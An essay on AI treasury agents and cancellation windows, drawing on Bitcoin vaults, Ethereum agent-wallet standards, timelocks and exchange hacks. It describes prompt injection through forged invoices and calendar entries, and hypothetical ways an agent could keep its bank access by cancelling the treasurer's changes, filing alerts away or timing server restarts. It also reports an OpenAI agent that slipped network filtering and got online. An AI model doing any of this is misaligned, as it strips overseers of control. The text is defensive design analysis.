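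Bishop describes a thief who waits for a genuine withdrawal and then competes for the coins. *BIP 345* prevents this attack because the coins in a genuine withdrawal can go only to the announced supplier or the recovery wallet. A thief with the trigger key has to start a separate withdrawal, which gives the owner a reason to cancel.

The treasury also no longer needs ten fixed-size vaults. It can withdraw any part of a balance, receive several deposits under the same scripts, and combine several vaults' coins in one withdrawal or recovery.

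A hash fixes the exact payment, but nobody can read the payee's name from it. The treasurer can compare it with the payment they drafted. A watchtower with access only to the blockchain can detect that somebody has committed to a payment but not whom it would pay, so the owner has to send it the full transaction through another channel. For the same reason, an agent's announcement needs to include readable details alongside any cryptographic commitment.

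When creating the vault, the owner still fixes the delay, the recovery destination, the key that can start a withdrawal and the form of the unfinished script. Only the amount and the payment details stay open. This division seems more useful than fixing everything or fixing nothing, and it carries over well to agents.

### Bitcoin's unfinished covenant proposals

O'Beirne withdrew *BIP 345* in May 2025, according to *Bitcoin Covenant Activation* (2026), an overview from Spark, a Bitcoin payments protocol. The proposal is now officially Closed, and *BIP 443* (Ingala, 2025) replaces it. *BIP 443* proposes OP_CHECKCONTRACTVERIFY, a general instruction that could be used for vaults and many other purposes. It lets an output carry a commitment to data. A script can then check the data attached to the coins it is spending and the scripts on the outputs it creates.

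A simple vault could store the payee's public key as that data. The trigger script would require a waiting output that carried the key, and after the delay the waiting script would check that the full amount went to that key. Splitting the coins in exact amounts would require a signature or another instruction, because *BIP 443* doesn't by itself fix how much each output receives. The proposal is still a draft. In August 2026, its sections on applications, the resources needed for validation, and changes to network policy contained only placeholders, and the activation method was undecided.

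CTV is also still a draft, although activation software exists. *BIP 119 CTV activation client*, a post on the developer forum Delving Bitcoin, sets a signalling period from 30 March 2026 to 30 March 2027. Miners must signal support in 1,815 of 2,016 blocks, or 90%, and the change could take effect in May 2027 at the earliest. Spark reported no miner signalling in late May 2026. Rubin made an earlier attempt to activate CTV in April 2022 but called it off after a few weeks.

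Spark sees governance as a bigger obstacle to covenants than engineering. Developers disagree about which instructions to adopt, and some now favour *BIP 446*, a newer proposal similar to CTV. Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy holds a large amount of bitcoin, argued in July 2026 that nobody should change Bitcoin's rules without near-unanimous consent. Spark's product works without covenants, so it has little reason to exaggerate their prospects, but the lack of signalling supports its pessimism.

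Developers have meanwhile kept working on co-signing servers, which imitate covenants by refusing to sign forbidden transactions. In November, Bitcoin Optech (2026) described a draft standard by Luke Carriere for these co-signers. Under the draft, each policy lists the transactions the co-signers may sign, with exact outputs, and the conditions for signing each one. Owners must use Bitcoin script for every restriction that script can enforce, and keep at least one spending path that needs no co-signer. The Bitcoin network doesn't enforce the co-signers' list, so the owner has to trust them to follow it, much as a company with an AI agent has to trust its executor.

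### A menu for an AI agent

An action menu is the complete list of action types an agent can cause, with the parameters permitted for each. For the treasury agent, the company might list in advance "pay a listed supplier up to $10,000 against a matching invoice". The agent chooses the supplier, amount and invoice when it makes a request, and the executor freezes those details when it announces the payment.

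*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict form of menu called the action-selector pattern. It defends against prompt injection, in which instructions in the text a model processes change what the model does. The model translates a request into one or more predefined actions, and the results never return to it. A shop's chatbot, for example, might be able to link to a customer's last order or direct the customer to the password or payment settings. No message could make it issue a refund, because the menu has no refund action. A menu entry can also be a template, such as a database query with gaps for the model to fill.

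Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this pattern immune to prompt injections, but the immunity depends on keeping untrusted data away from the model as well as on the short list of actions. The treasury agent has to read invoices, so a forged invoice could lead it to choose a permitted payment to the wrong supplier, although the list limits what the forger can gain.

Plan-then-execute is a looser pattern in which the agent chooses its actions in response to a request but must fix the list before reading outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email John Doe. A malicious calendar entry can't add another action or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. The plan therefore fixes less than a CTV hash would, and less than a cancellable payment requires.

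Wallets for agents apply the same idea to payments. Cronian and Johnson (2026), in *ERC-8196*, define a standard for wallets on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs known as smart contracts. The wallet carries out an agent's request only if the request complies with a policy that the owner has registered. Each policy specifies:

- the agent and the owner,
- permitted actions, such as "transfer" and "swap",
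- contracts the agent may call and contracts it may not,
- a maximum value per transaction and, optionally, per day,
- the dates on which the policy starts and expires,
- the highest risk score the agent may have, in a field confusingly named `minVerificationScore`.

These fields are not enough for a company that pays suppliers in dollar-linked tokens. The wallet sends such a token by calling the token's contract, with the supplier's address and the amount included in the call data. The policy has no field for permitted payees. Its caps are in wei, the smallest unit of Ethereum's own currency, so a wallet that compared only the amount of that currency with the cap would count a $400,000 token transfer as zero. A wallet could decode the call data and check the real amount and payee, but the standard doesn't specify how.

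It also leaves each wallet to decide what "transfer" means. The agent signs a message containing the action's name, but the function that executes the request doesn't receive that name, so the wallet has to infer the action from the data. A commenter on Carriere's draft raised a similar concern about co-signers, saying that two programs could accept the same policy but enforce different conditions. The commenter wanted the policy's hash to cover the exact checking rules, and Carriere agreed to specify them.

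*ERC-8196* provides no cancellation window. If a request passes the checks, the wallet executes it immediately. The owner can revoke the policy to stop later requests, but would need another contract to hold each payment for a fixed time.

A spending allowance is simpler. Under Ethereum's usual token standard, an owner can authorise another address to take tokens up to a total amount, and each withdrawal reduces what remains. A basic allowance doesn't restrict the payees, the size of each payment or the period in which the agent may spend. It does cap the total, whereas even a daily cap is optional under *ERC-8196*. An agent with a $450,000 allowance can lose all of it in one payment. An agent limited only to $10,000 per payment could empty the $10 million treasury in 1,000 payments.

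### What takes the place of the deleted key

The nearest equivalent to deleting a vault's key is never to give the agent a general credential. The executor keeps the bank login, and the agent sends only structured requests. A request might contain a menu entry, a supplier number, an amount and an invoice number. The executor rejects everything else.

The restriction fails if the agent can reach the bank another way, such as through a browser that is already logged in. It can also fail if a menu entry allows more than it appears to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an agent limited to specific computer commands, such as the file-search command `find`, might still run arbitrary code if the software doesn't clean its inputs properly. A company therefore has to check what each menu entry can do with every input it accepts, which is particularly hard when the input is free text.

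The executor still holds the general credential, so it can probably do anything the bank allows the account holder to do. Only its software limits it to the menu. The company could reduce that power by asking the bank for a login that can pay only listed suppliers, although somebody at the company or the bank could still change the list.

In *ERC-8196*, the owner can register a new policy at any time. At a company, the people who can change the list of permitted actions might include the treasurer, two system administrators and the vendor of the executor's software. The agent can effectively change the list too if it can edit the executor's code or persuade a helpdesk to add a supplier. With a deleted-key vault, nobody can change the permitted actions, including the owner.

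But the power to make exceptions can also save the company. Suppose the treasurer hears on a Friday evening that the company's bank may fail and wants to move $6 million to another bank. The menu permits only supplier payments of up to $10,000. The treasurer can make the transfer by hand if the company has kept a separate human login. If it has removed everyone's general access to imitate a vault, someone must change the menu first, which may involve a mandatory delay.

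Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe less dramatic losses. A chatbot that accepts only requests resembling a prepared list will block legitimate requests that its developers didn't foresee. Limiting a file assistant to hard-coded commands protects it from malicious files but removes most of its ability to search by meaning. Carriere's rule that owners must keep a path that doesn't require the co-signer seems sensible for agents too. The company could keep an emergency route for humans that takes several people to use and isn't among the agent's permitted actions.

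### Fifty permitted payments

A company can review every entry on a menu and still miss what the entries do together. With 12 actions and five steps, allowing repeats and counting different orders separately, the number of possible sequences is

$$12^5=248{,}832.$$

A reviewer who spent one minute on each sequence would need about 4,150 hours, or two years of 40-hour weeks. If each action also had ten possible settings, there would be about 24.9 billion sequences.

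The hard part is recognising in advance that a particular combination of actions is dangerous. The number of sequences is a smaller problem than it looks, because most are harmless and a computer could check all 248,832 quickly if somebody could define the harm. A person could review the 144 ordered pairs of actions in an afternoon.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an agent that has committed to using only two commands, `find`, which searches for files, and `mv`, which moves them. Both are useful for tidying a folder, but a prompt injection could still make the agent find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Both commands are on the approved plan, and the harm depends on which files the agent finds and where it puts them.

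Payments can cause harm without any variety at all. Suppose the treasury's menu allows payments of up to $10,000, and a fraudulent supplier sends 50 invoices for $9,000 each. The agent pays all of them:

$$50\times \$9{,}000=\$450{,}000.$$

The total is larger than the single $400,000 payment that the limit would have blocked. The agent needn't be malicious, because it may believe every invoice is genuine. Each payment can also go through its cancellation window without alerting anybody. By the thirty-first invoice, the treasurer sees a modest request from a supplier the company has already paid 30 times, so the fraud may look more trustworthy than it did at the start.

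One response is to cap totals across payments. The table assumes that the agent submits the 50 invoices as quickly as the rules allow.

| Rule | One payment of $400,000 | Fifty payments of $9,000 to one new supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance of $450,000 in total | Goes through | All go through |
| Limit of $10,000 per payment | Executor refuses it | All go through |
| The same limit, plus $50,000 a day | Executor refuses it | Five a day go through, for ten days |
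| The same limit, plus $50,000 in total for each new supplier | Executor refuses it | Five go through |

The daily cap gives the company ten days to notice, but doesn't reduce the final loss if nobody does. If the cap resets at midnight, the agent could make five payments just before midnight and five just after, sending $90,000 within minutes. A cap over any 24-hour period would prevent this. *ERC-8196* doesn't specify which kind of cap its optional daily cap is.

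A fraudster can get around a cap on each new supplier by using ten company names and sending five invoices from each. The company could cap total payments to all new suppliers instead, but it must leave room for real business. If it normally pays new suppliers $300,000 a month, a cap much below that would block genuine invoices. With a monthly cap of $500,000, a fraudster could still take about $200,000 in an ordinary month without blocking any genuine payments.

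Limits on the order of actions address a different set of combinations. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their patterns on the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The treasury could apply a narrower version by blocking payments to any supplier for seven days after the agent adds it to the list. A file assistant could lose permission to write to public drives after opening a private folder.

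A single rule of this kind removes few sequences. Suppose the executor forbids action B at any point after action A. If A never appears, the other 11 actions can fill the five steps in $11^5$ ways. If A first appears at a particular step, the steps before it can't contain A and the steps after it can't contain B, which leaves $11^4$ possibilities for each of the five positions. The number of permitted sequences is therefore

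$$11^5+5\times 11^4=234{,}256.$$

The rule removes 14,576 sequences, or about 6%. That percentage is a poor measure of safety, because removing those sequences could be enough if they include the dangerous ones. But an order rule doesn't prevent 50 identical payments, and it can fail if one agent performs action A and another performs action B.

The executor could also present a whole plan for review. A treasurer who saw "50 payments, $450,000 in total, all to a supplier added last month" would be much more likely to spot the fraud than one who saw 50 separate invoices. This works only if the agent knows the whole plan at the start. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that this is difficult when each command depends on earlier results. In their database example, an agent that can't see the results of its queries can't judge whether it has enough data to answer the question.

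Plan review also misses a fraudster who sends one invoice a day, because no plan contains more than one payment. The executor could keep its own record of payments and show the supplier's running total with each pending one. At the thirty-first invoice, the treasurer would see that paying it would bring the total to $279,000. The executor should calculate that figure itself, since the agent may have accepted the forged explanation for the earlier payments.

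All these limits depend on control over the list of permitted actions. If a $10,000 cap blocks a payment, the agent or the supplier may ask somebody to raise the cap. The company can treat that change as a pending action with its own cancellation window, preferably longer than the window for a payment, because one change could permit hundreds of payments. A change that removes permissions can take effect immediately, much as a vault delays withdrawals but not recovery.

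The start date in *ERC-8196* could provide this delay. The owner could register a policy on Monday that starts on Thursday, and revoke it in between if something looked wrong. But the standard sets no minimum wait, so a thief with the owner's key could register a policy that starts at once. The wallet would need an extra rule that made every new policy wait three days, and removing that rule would have to take at least as long. On the Friday evening when the bank may be failing, the treasurer would also have to wait three days for a new menu entry, so the company would need its separate human route to move the $6 million in time.

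## Who can cancel, and what cancellation must reach

Whoever can cancel a company's payments can also stop the company from paying anyone. Suppose seven directors control a treasury and five must agree to cancel a payment. A forged invoice that arrives on a Friday night will probably get paid, because nobody can reach five directors before the cancellation window closes. If any director can cancel alone, a thief with one director's key can cancel the payroll every time the others submit it.

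Organisations that run on blockchains have already faced this problem, and some have lost a lot of money by getting it wrong.

### Schedule, execute and cancel

A smart-contract timelock is a program on a blockchain that holds an operation for a minimum time before anyone can execute it. Users can schedule an operation, execute it once the time is up, or cancel it.

OpenZeppelin, a company that publishes smart-contract code for other developers, gives each of these powers to a separate role. Its *Timelock* documentation for the Sui blockchain gives the example of an exchange changing its trading fee, with a minimum delay of 24 hours and a grace period of seven days.

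1. A proposer schedules the new fee. The timelock stores the figure and fixes the times at which the operation becomes ready and expires.
2. For at least 24 hours the operation waits, and a canceller can remove it.
3. After the delay, an executor tells the timelock to release the stored figure, and the exchange's program applies it.
4. If nobody does this within seven days, the operation expires and the proposer has to start again.

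An operation scheduled at 09:00 on Monday can therefore run from 09:00 on Tuesday until just before 09:00 the following Tuesday. Later changes to the settings don't move those times. Anyone who wants to shorten the delay must first wait out the existing one, so a thief can't immediately set it to zero.

OpenZeppelin's executor can only start an operation whose details the timelock already holds, so it has much less power than an AI agent's executor, which holds the bank credentials. The owner can even let anybody start an operation that is ready.

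The exchange's program must also check that it is using the right timelock. OpenZeppelin warns developers who use its lower-level functions that omitting this check silently disables the delay, presumably because an attacker could substitute a timelock with a shorter delay.

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, uses an older timelock in which a single administrator schedules, executes and cancels. In *Timelock Guard*, Cuesta Cañada (2026) criticises both this design and OpenZeppelin's. Cancelling requires either the same permissions as scheduling, which may mean collecting a full set of signatures during an attack, or a separate privileged party, whom the organisation must choose and protect. The timelocks also store only a hash of each operation, so it is hard to see which operations are pending. OpenZeppelin's Sui version avoids this last problem by storing the details of each operation.

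The complaints about cancellation seem fair, although Cuesta Cañada was introducing a competing design from Optimism, which runs a network built on Ethereum. Optimism's answer to them is unusually detailed.

### One signature to cancel, and then two

Optimism built its Timelock Guard for Safe wallets. A Safe is a smart-contract wallet with several owners. A minimum number of them, called the quorum, must sign each transaction. A guard is an add-on that checks each transaction before the wallet executes it. The Timelock Guard blocks any transaction that the owners didn't schedule far enough in advance.

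Suppose the treasury's wallet has seven owners and a quorum of five. To pay a supplier, five owners sign the payment and one of them schedules it. The guard checks the signatures and stores the whole transaction with its earliest execution time. The owners don't have to sign again after the delay, but Optimism's *Safer Safes*, the specification for the production version, requires a current owner to send the final instruction. A thief who has only copied signatures therefore can't complete the payment.

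The guard keeps a public queue from which anyone can retrieve every pending transaction with its full details. Other timelocks only record an event when someone schedules a transaction, and in Cuesta Cañada's experience, monitoring software often misses these events or can be fooled into missing them.

An owner cancels by signing a message that names the pending transaction. The message calls a function that does nothing, and the guard counts the signatures on it. This lets owners cancel with the tools they already use for payments. The guard never accepts the same transaction twice, even after a cancellation. Otherwise, someone with a copy of the signatures could schedule a cancelled payment again, or keep rescheduling a genuine one so that its delay never ended.

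The number of signatures needed to cancel starts at one. It rises by one with each consecutive cancellation and returns to one after a successful execution. It can't rise above the quorum, or above the blocking threshold, which is the smallest number of owners who could stop every transaction by refusing to sign. With $n$ owners and a quorum of $q$, the blocking threshold is $n-q+1$. After $k$ cancellations in a row, the next one needs

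$$c_k=\min(k+1,\; q,\; n-q+1)$$

signatures.

For the 5-of-7 wallet, the blocking threshold is $7-5+1=3$, so the cap is three and the sequence runs 1, 2, 3, 3 and so on. A 4-of-7 wallet has a blocking threshold of $7-4+1=4$ and a quorum of four, so its sequence runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and so on. The cap gives attackers little new power, because three owners of the 5-of-7 wallet can already block every payment by refusing to sign.

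| Keys a thief holds | 5-of-7 wallet | 4-of-7 wallet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can cancel one transaction, but not the next | The same |
| 2 | Can cancel two in a row | The same |
| 3 | Can cancel everything | Can cancel three in a row |
| 4 | Can cancel everything | Can cancel everything, and can also schedule payments |

The rising threshold matters most when the owners try to remove a stolen key. If one signature were always enough to cancel, the thief could cancel every attempt. Under Optimism's rule, the thief can cancel the first attempt, but that raises the threshold to two signatures, so the thief can't stop the second. If the owners resubmit the change after each cancellation, with a one-day delay they need about two days to remove one stolen key, or three days to remove two.

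Until then, a thief with a single key could cancel every second transaction, because each successful payment resets the threshold to one. The owners would have to sign each cancelled transaction again in a slightly different form and wait out another full delay.

A thief with a whole quorum of keys is much more dangerous. Suppose the thief holds five keys to the 5-of-7 wallet and schedules three large payments on the same afternoon. The two honest owners can cancel the first payment with one signature and the second with two, but the third needs three. In a 4-of-7 wallet with four stolen keys, the three honest owners could cancel three payments but not a fourth. Whenever the quorum is more than half of the owners, a thief with a full quorum can keep scheduling payments until the honest owners can't cancel one. In a 3-of-7 wallet, cancelling a payment never takes more than three signatures,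 so if a thief had three keys, the four honest owners could cancel every payment.

Cuesta Cañada acknowledges that unwanted transactions could overwhelm the timelock. In that case, Optimism expects the organisation to bypass the timelock and pause its system. Optimism provides a way to do this through a module, an add-on that can act for the wallet without the owners' usual signatures. The guard doesn't delay actions taken through modules, so every module has to be safe without a delay.

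The guard works best when a thief has signatures but few keys. Cuesta Cañada thinks a timelock could probably have prevented the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) puts the loss at $1.5 billion. If a thief tricks five owners into signing a payment, the owners still have their keys, and any one of them can cancel it. But somebody has to read the queue and realise that the payment is wrong, and the owners who just signed it may not be the best people to do that.

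### Losing the power to cancel

An unauthorized person can gain the power to cancel, and the rightful holder can lose it. O'Beirne and Sanders compare these risks in *BIP 345*, a withdrawn proposal for Bitcoin vaults. Owners could choose between two kinds of recovery when setting up a vault.

Unauthorised recovery needs no key, so anyone who knows where the vaulted coins are and can present the recovery script can send them to the recovery wallet. The script is secret at first because the vault contains only its hash. Using the script makes it public, and anyone can then trigger recovery for every other vault with the same script. O'Beirne and Sanders therefore advise owners to expect to recover all those vaults together. If the treasury had ten of them and cancelled one suspicious withdrawal, a stranger could send the coins in the other nine to the recovery wallet.

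Authorised recovery requires an extra key. A company can then recover one vault without exposing the rest, and it has more freedom in how it pays fees. But if it loses the key, it can't cancel anything. A thief who steals the key can trigger unwanted recoveries or cause delays by broadcasting a recovery transaction with a very low fee. The owner can overcome such a delay by offering a higher fee. The thief can't take the coins, because they can go only to the recovery wallet, which has different keys.

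O'Beirne and Sanders recommend authorised recovery with a simple key that the owner writes down offline and copies. Normal advice is to avoid copying keys that can spend money, because each copy is another chance of theft. Copying the recovery key makes sense because losing it along with the key for ordinary withdrawals probably means losing the coins, which is worse than the trouble a thief could cause with it.

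The same reasoning suggests letting several people cancel an AI agent's payments. If only the treasurer can cancel, a bad payment could go through because the treasurer's phone is dead. Letting four more people cancel would make abuse easier, but for most payments the worst result would be an invoice paid late. Optimism's rising threshold would look more attractive for a company that must pay $300 million to settle trades by noon, because a late payment could ruin it.

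Optimism also plans for owners who have lost too many keys to act. A wallet can name a fallback owner, who may challenge the existing owners to show that they still control it. If they don't respond in time, the fallback owner takes over. The owners respond by sending an ordinary transaction, which must also wait out the timelock. *Safer Safes* therefore requires the response period to be at least twice the timelock's delay, so a three-day delay requires at least six days. Any design that puts cancellations through the same queue as payments needs similar extra time.

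### Why the agent must not control cancellation

Optimism's rule relies on transactions being hard to propose, since each one needs a quorum of signatures. An AI agent, however, can propose a payment in seconds. Suppose a treasury agent assigned to clear unpaid invoices resubmits a payment under a new reference number each time it is cancelled. If the company used the 4-of-7 sequence, the first cancellation would need one person but the fourth would need four, so the agent could make the payment harder to stop without intending to.

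For an agent, it makes more sense to count cancellations against the proposer. After two cancelled payments in a row, the executor could refuse further proposals until a person had looked into the problem. One signature would still be enough to cancel.

The agent also shouldn't be able to cancel people's actions. If it can cancel anything in the queue, it can keep its access to the bank indefinitely by cancelling every change the treasurer schedules to remove it. In OpenZeppelin's terms, the agent needs only the proposer's role. The treasurer and some colleagues can be cancellers, and a separate group should decide who holds each role. OpenZeppelin requires a wait before changes to the delay, the grace period or whether anyone may execute. In its example, however, an administrator grants roles directly, so an agent with the administrator's key could probably make itself a canceller without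 waiting.

Specifying who can cancel an action isn't enough, because the agent may be able to interfere with cancellation indirectly. Suppose alerts about pending payments arrive in a mailbox that the agent sorts. It could file an alert under "routine", and the treasurer would never see it. Or if the agent maintains the server that hosts the company's cancellation page, a harmless restart at 07:55 could prevent the treasurer from cancelling a payment due at 08:00.

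The company therefore has to identify everything a cancellation depends on, including the alert, the login, the network connection and the program that records the decision. It then has to check that the agent can't change or delay any of them. If the agent has broad access to the company's computers, the company may need separate equipment. A phone that receives alerts directly from the executor would be an inexpensive first step.

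### What a cancellation leaves behind

Cancelling a payment to a supplier is usually safe because the money stays in the account, but cancelling part of a longer job may not be. Suppose the agent has agreed to buy €5 million of equipment and has two actions pending: paying the deposit, and buying euros in advance so that a change in the exchange rate can't raise the price. If the treasurer cancels only the currency purchase, the company still owes the supplier and will pay more if the euro rises.

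Cancelling a single action can do more damage in infrastructure. An agent moving a database might copy the records to a new server, switch off the old one and then direct customers to the new one. If a person cancels only the last action, the service stays offline, and it might have been safer to let the move finish.

OpenZeppelin partly solves this by letting a proposer name a predecessor for an operation, meaning another operation that it depends on. If the agent names the currency purchase as the predecessor of the deposit, cancelling the purchase also blocks the deposit. But this works only if the later action hasn't happened yet and somebody identified the dependency in advance.

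For each type of action, the company needs to decide beforehand what a cancellation will leave in place. Cancelling a payment could leave the money where it is and send the supplier a notice. The executor could keep the old database running until the new one has served customers for a day, so cancelling at any point leaves one working copy. A Bitcoin vault sends cancelled withdrawals to the recovery wallet, which is safe only if nobody has stolen its keys.

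If an action cannot be stopped safely partway through, the delay should come before its first step. The treasurer would then see the whole database move as a single pending action and could cancel it while the old server was still running.

### Old signatures at Drift

In April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform. Weeks earlier, they had obtained the signatures they needed. Because those signatures didn't expire and there was no delay between approval and execution, the thieves could wait for a convenient moment and then act at once.

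A Bitcoin vault also relies on signatures made in advance, but a thief who uses a stolen one only starts a delay during which the owner can cancel. Drift's signatures authorised actions with no such delay. Signing in advance made the theft easier because the signers had no further chance to object.

The Timelock Guard starts its clock when somebody schedules a transaction, however old the signatures are, just as a relative timelock starts when a withdrawal confirms. With the guard in place, the signers would have had the full delay to notice the transaction in the queue and cancel it with one signature. If nobody had been watching, the thieves could still have executed it if they also had an owner's key or an owner's help.

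An expiry date would have helped even without a delay or anyone watching. If the signatures had lapsed after 24 hours, the thieves would have had to use them by then or obtain new ones. Expiry wouldn't stop a thief who is ready to act on the first day, so it is a weaker defence than a monitored delay, but it does prevent forgotten signatures from accumulating for years.

### Permissions that survived at Binance

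On 29 October 2026, thieves stole far more from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, estimated the impact at about $6.3 billion. Its early finding was that the attacker might have used an engineer's laptop to reach an internal service and submit unauthorised withdrawals.

Part of the theft relied on an Ethereum feature that lets an ordinary account delegate its powers to a program. The holder of the account's key signs the delegation once, and the program can then move the account's assets without a new signature for each transfer. The delegation lasts until the key holder signs a replacement.

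The thieves got one of Binance's main Ethereum wallets to delegate its powers to a program they controlled. Less than four minutes later, the program emptied the wallet in a single transaction, according to 龙's *币安惊魂夜*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese translation of an analysis by the security company Blockaid, puts that first loss at about $2.5 billion.

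The delegation remained in force after the wallet was emptied. According to Blockaid's analysis, the thieves later used the same wallet to take assets from a smart-contract account belonging to Binance. This was possible because the delegated program could use any power the wallet had over other accounts.

Binance's list of precautions includes suspending deposits and withdrawals and, separately, revoking the affected address's authorisation. It needed both because transfers through the delegated program go straight to the Ethereum network, bypassing Binance's withdrawal service. Even with every customer withdrawal blocked, the program could still move assets until Binance revoked the delegation.

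Revoking the delegation couldn't have stopped the whole theft either. Tomlin (2026) found in *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* that the thieves used the delegation against at least one address and took assets from others through regular transfers. The Wallstreetcn report cites a count of 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.4 billion, that left in a single block. Bitcoin has no equivalent delegation, so those coins must have left by another route.

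Investigators also disagreed about how the thieves obtained the signatures. Blockaid's analysis blames a leaked private key. Binance said it had found no evidence of a leak, and TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* points to a break-in at the systems that sign for Binance's wallets. A complete cancellation would require different steps in each case. A thief with the key can sign a new delegation as soon as Binance revokes the old one, so Binance would have to move everything to accounts with new keys. If the thief controls the signing system but has no copy of the key, Binance can cut off the thief's access to that system and then revoke the delegation.

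Once the assets had left, Binance had to depend on other companies to freeze them. It said partners had frozen about $3 billion, while TRM Labs counted about $2.7 billion frozen and roughly $2.4 billion still in the thieves' hands. Issuers of dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, but ether and bitcoin have no issuer who could do the same.

An exchange could delay new delegations by a day while still processing withdrawals immediately. Customers wouldn't accept a day's wait for every withdrawal, but even a wallet that makes thousands of payments a day should rarely need to give a new program full control, so delaying delegations would inconvenience almost nobody. The delay would have to be enforced outside the signing system, perhaps by a smart-contract wallet, because a thief who controlled the signing system could otherwise switch it off. The delay wouldn't have protected the wallets that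 lost money through ordinary transfers.

### Cancelling everything that is still valid

The Drift and Binance thefts both used outstanding authority, and an AI agent can build up such authority too. Suppose the treasurer cancels the $400,000 payment at 07:00 because a forged invoice seems to have taken control of the agent. The money is safe for now, but the agent may have left other permissions in place.

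| What may still work | What ends it |
|---|---|
| Other pending actions | Clearing the queue |
| Signed transactions that nobody has submitted | Making the signatures unusable, or moving the money |
| An allowance to spend tokens | Setting the allowance to zero |
| A delegation to another program | Signing a replacement |
| A login or access key | Revoking it at the bank |
| Permissions the agent gave to other agents | Revoking each one |

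The bank has to stop accepting the agent's access key, because another program may still have a copy after the agent's own is deleted. The company also has to cut off whatever can create new permissions before it revokes the old ones. If the company sets the agent's allowance to zero while the agent can still sign, the agent can raise it again a minute later.

Optimism's specification shows how a cancelled transaction can become executable again. The guard records the owners' cancellation, but their original signatures remain valid. If the owners later remove the guard, someone with a copy of those signatures may be able to execute the transaction. Clearing the guard's settings empties the queue in one step but also makes cancelled transactions eligible for scheduling again.

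Each Safe transaction carries a sequence number, and the wallet accepts each number only once. Optimism advises owners to move the wallet's counter past every transaction that might still have valid signatures. Owners could do this by executing harmless transactions with those numbers, which would make the old signatures useless with or without the guard. A company could number its agent's permissions similarly. Raising the number from 17 to 18 at the bank would cancel every permission marked 17, including copies the company didn't know about.

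Cancelling everything, like an emergency stop, also holds up the payroll. The company therefore needs one way to cancel a single payment and another to end all the agent's authority. The larger power is more tempting to abuse. One compromise would be to let any authorised person suspend the agent for 24 hours, but require a second person to extend or repeat the suspension. A thief with one person's login could then stop the agent for a day but no longer.

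A company will sometimes miss a permission, so each one should also expire. Let $r_i$ be the most that a missed permission $i$ allows somebody to spend per day, $e_i$ the day it expires, $t$ the day of the cancellation, and $B$ the balance of the account. The possible loss through missed permissions is at most

$$L\le \min\left(B,\;\sum_i r_i(e_i-t)\right).$$

If the company misses one permission to spend $50,000 a day, it can lose up to $350,000 when the permission has seven days left, or $4.5 million when it has 90. If the permission never expires, somebody could empty the $10 million treasury in 200 days. These figures assume that the daily cap applies to any 24-hour period and that the permission can't create others. The Binance delegation had no daily cap, so an expiry date a week away would not have limited the first theft.

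Short expiry periods also cause failures. If the agent's permission lapses at 02:00 on payday, the staff don't get paid until somebody renews it. A Bitcoin vault built from pre-signed transactions can't use expiring signatures, because the owner has destroyed the key and can't sign replacements.

For an agent, the expiry date could depend on what the permission allows. Permission to pay $200 to a regular supplier might last a month, while permission to move $400,000 might last only until the payment is due. The agent must not be able to renew either one, because a seven-day permission is in practice permanent if the executor automatically renews it when the agent asks.

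## How long the cancellation window should be

A cancellation window works only if it is longer than the time people need to stop the action. If its length is $W$, then

$$T_{\text{notice}}+T_{\text{decide}}+T_{\text{effect}}<W.$$

The window opens when the agent announces the action. Before it closes, somebody has to notice a problem and decide to cancel, and the cancellation has to take effect.

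The six-hour window on the treasury's $400,000 payment is too short by this test. The agent announces the payment at 02:00 and the treasurer sees it at 07:00. A phone call to the supplier would settle whether the invoice is genuine, but the supplier's office opens at 09:00, an hour after the payment goes out. The treasurer can cancel on suspicion and have the agent announce the payment again after the call. If the invoice is genuine, the supplier is then paid at about 15:00, seven hours late.

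Detecting a problem can take much less time than stopping it. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. About nine-tenths of the time between the first successful question and the shutdown therefore passed after the alert had been acknowledged.

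OpenAI had published much faster targets a month earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. If the alert has the highest priority and staff can't rule it out within another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. If the September alert had that priority, staff took about five times as long as they should have.

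OpenAI has also built a system for stopping models. *Control Room* reports that it halts a job's model output 35 seconds after the decision to intervene, and that it also stops output if the system itself fails. This shortens only the time a decision takes to have effect. If the alert and the decision each take their full 30 minutes, the 35 seconds make up about 1% of the total, and a cancellation window would still have to last more than an hour. Halting a model's output also doesn't cancel a payment the model has already announced, because the executor is holding that payment.

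### A simple model of the trade-off

The time people need to notice and cancel a mistake varies, so no practical window is long enough for every case. A longer window lets people catch more mistakes but delays every legitimate payment. Swambo describes the delay on a Bitcoin vault as a trade-off between security and access to the money, and argues that standard wallets with several signers can't offer that trade-off in the same way.

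A small model shows how the trade-off works. It is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. For one action, let

- $p$ be the probability that the action is harmful,
- $L$ be the loss if a harmful action goes ahead,
- $\lambda$ be the rate per hour at which people notice harmful actions,
- $c$ be the cost of each hour of delay.

If people are equally likely to notice at any moment, the chance that a harmful action is still unnoticed after $W$ hours is $e^{-\lambda W}$. The expected cost is then

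$$C(W)=pL\,e^{-\lambda W}+cW.$$

The best window is the one at which another hour of delay would cost exactly as much as it saved:

$$W^*=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\!\left(\frac{\lambda pL}{c}\right).$$

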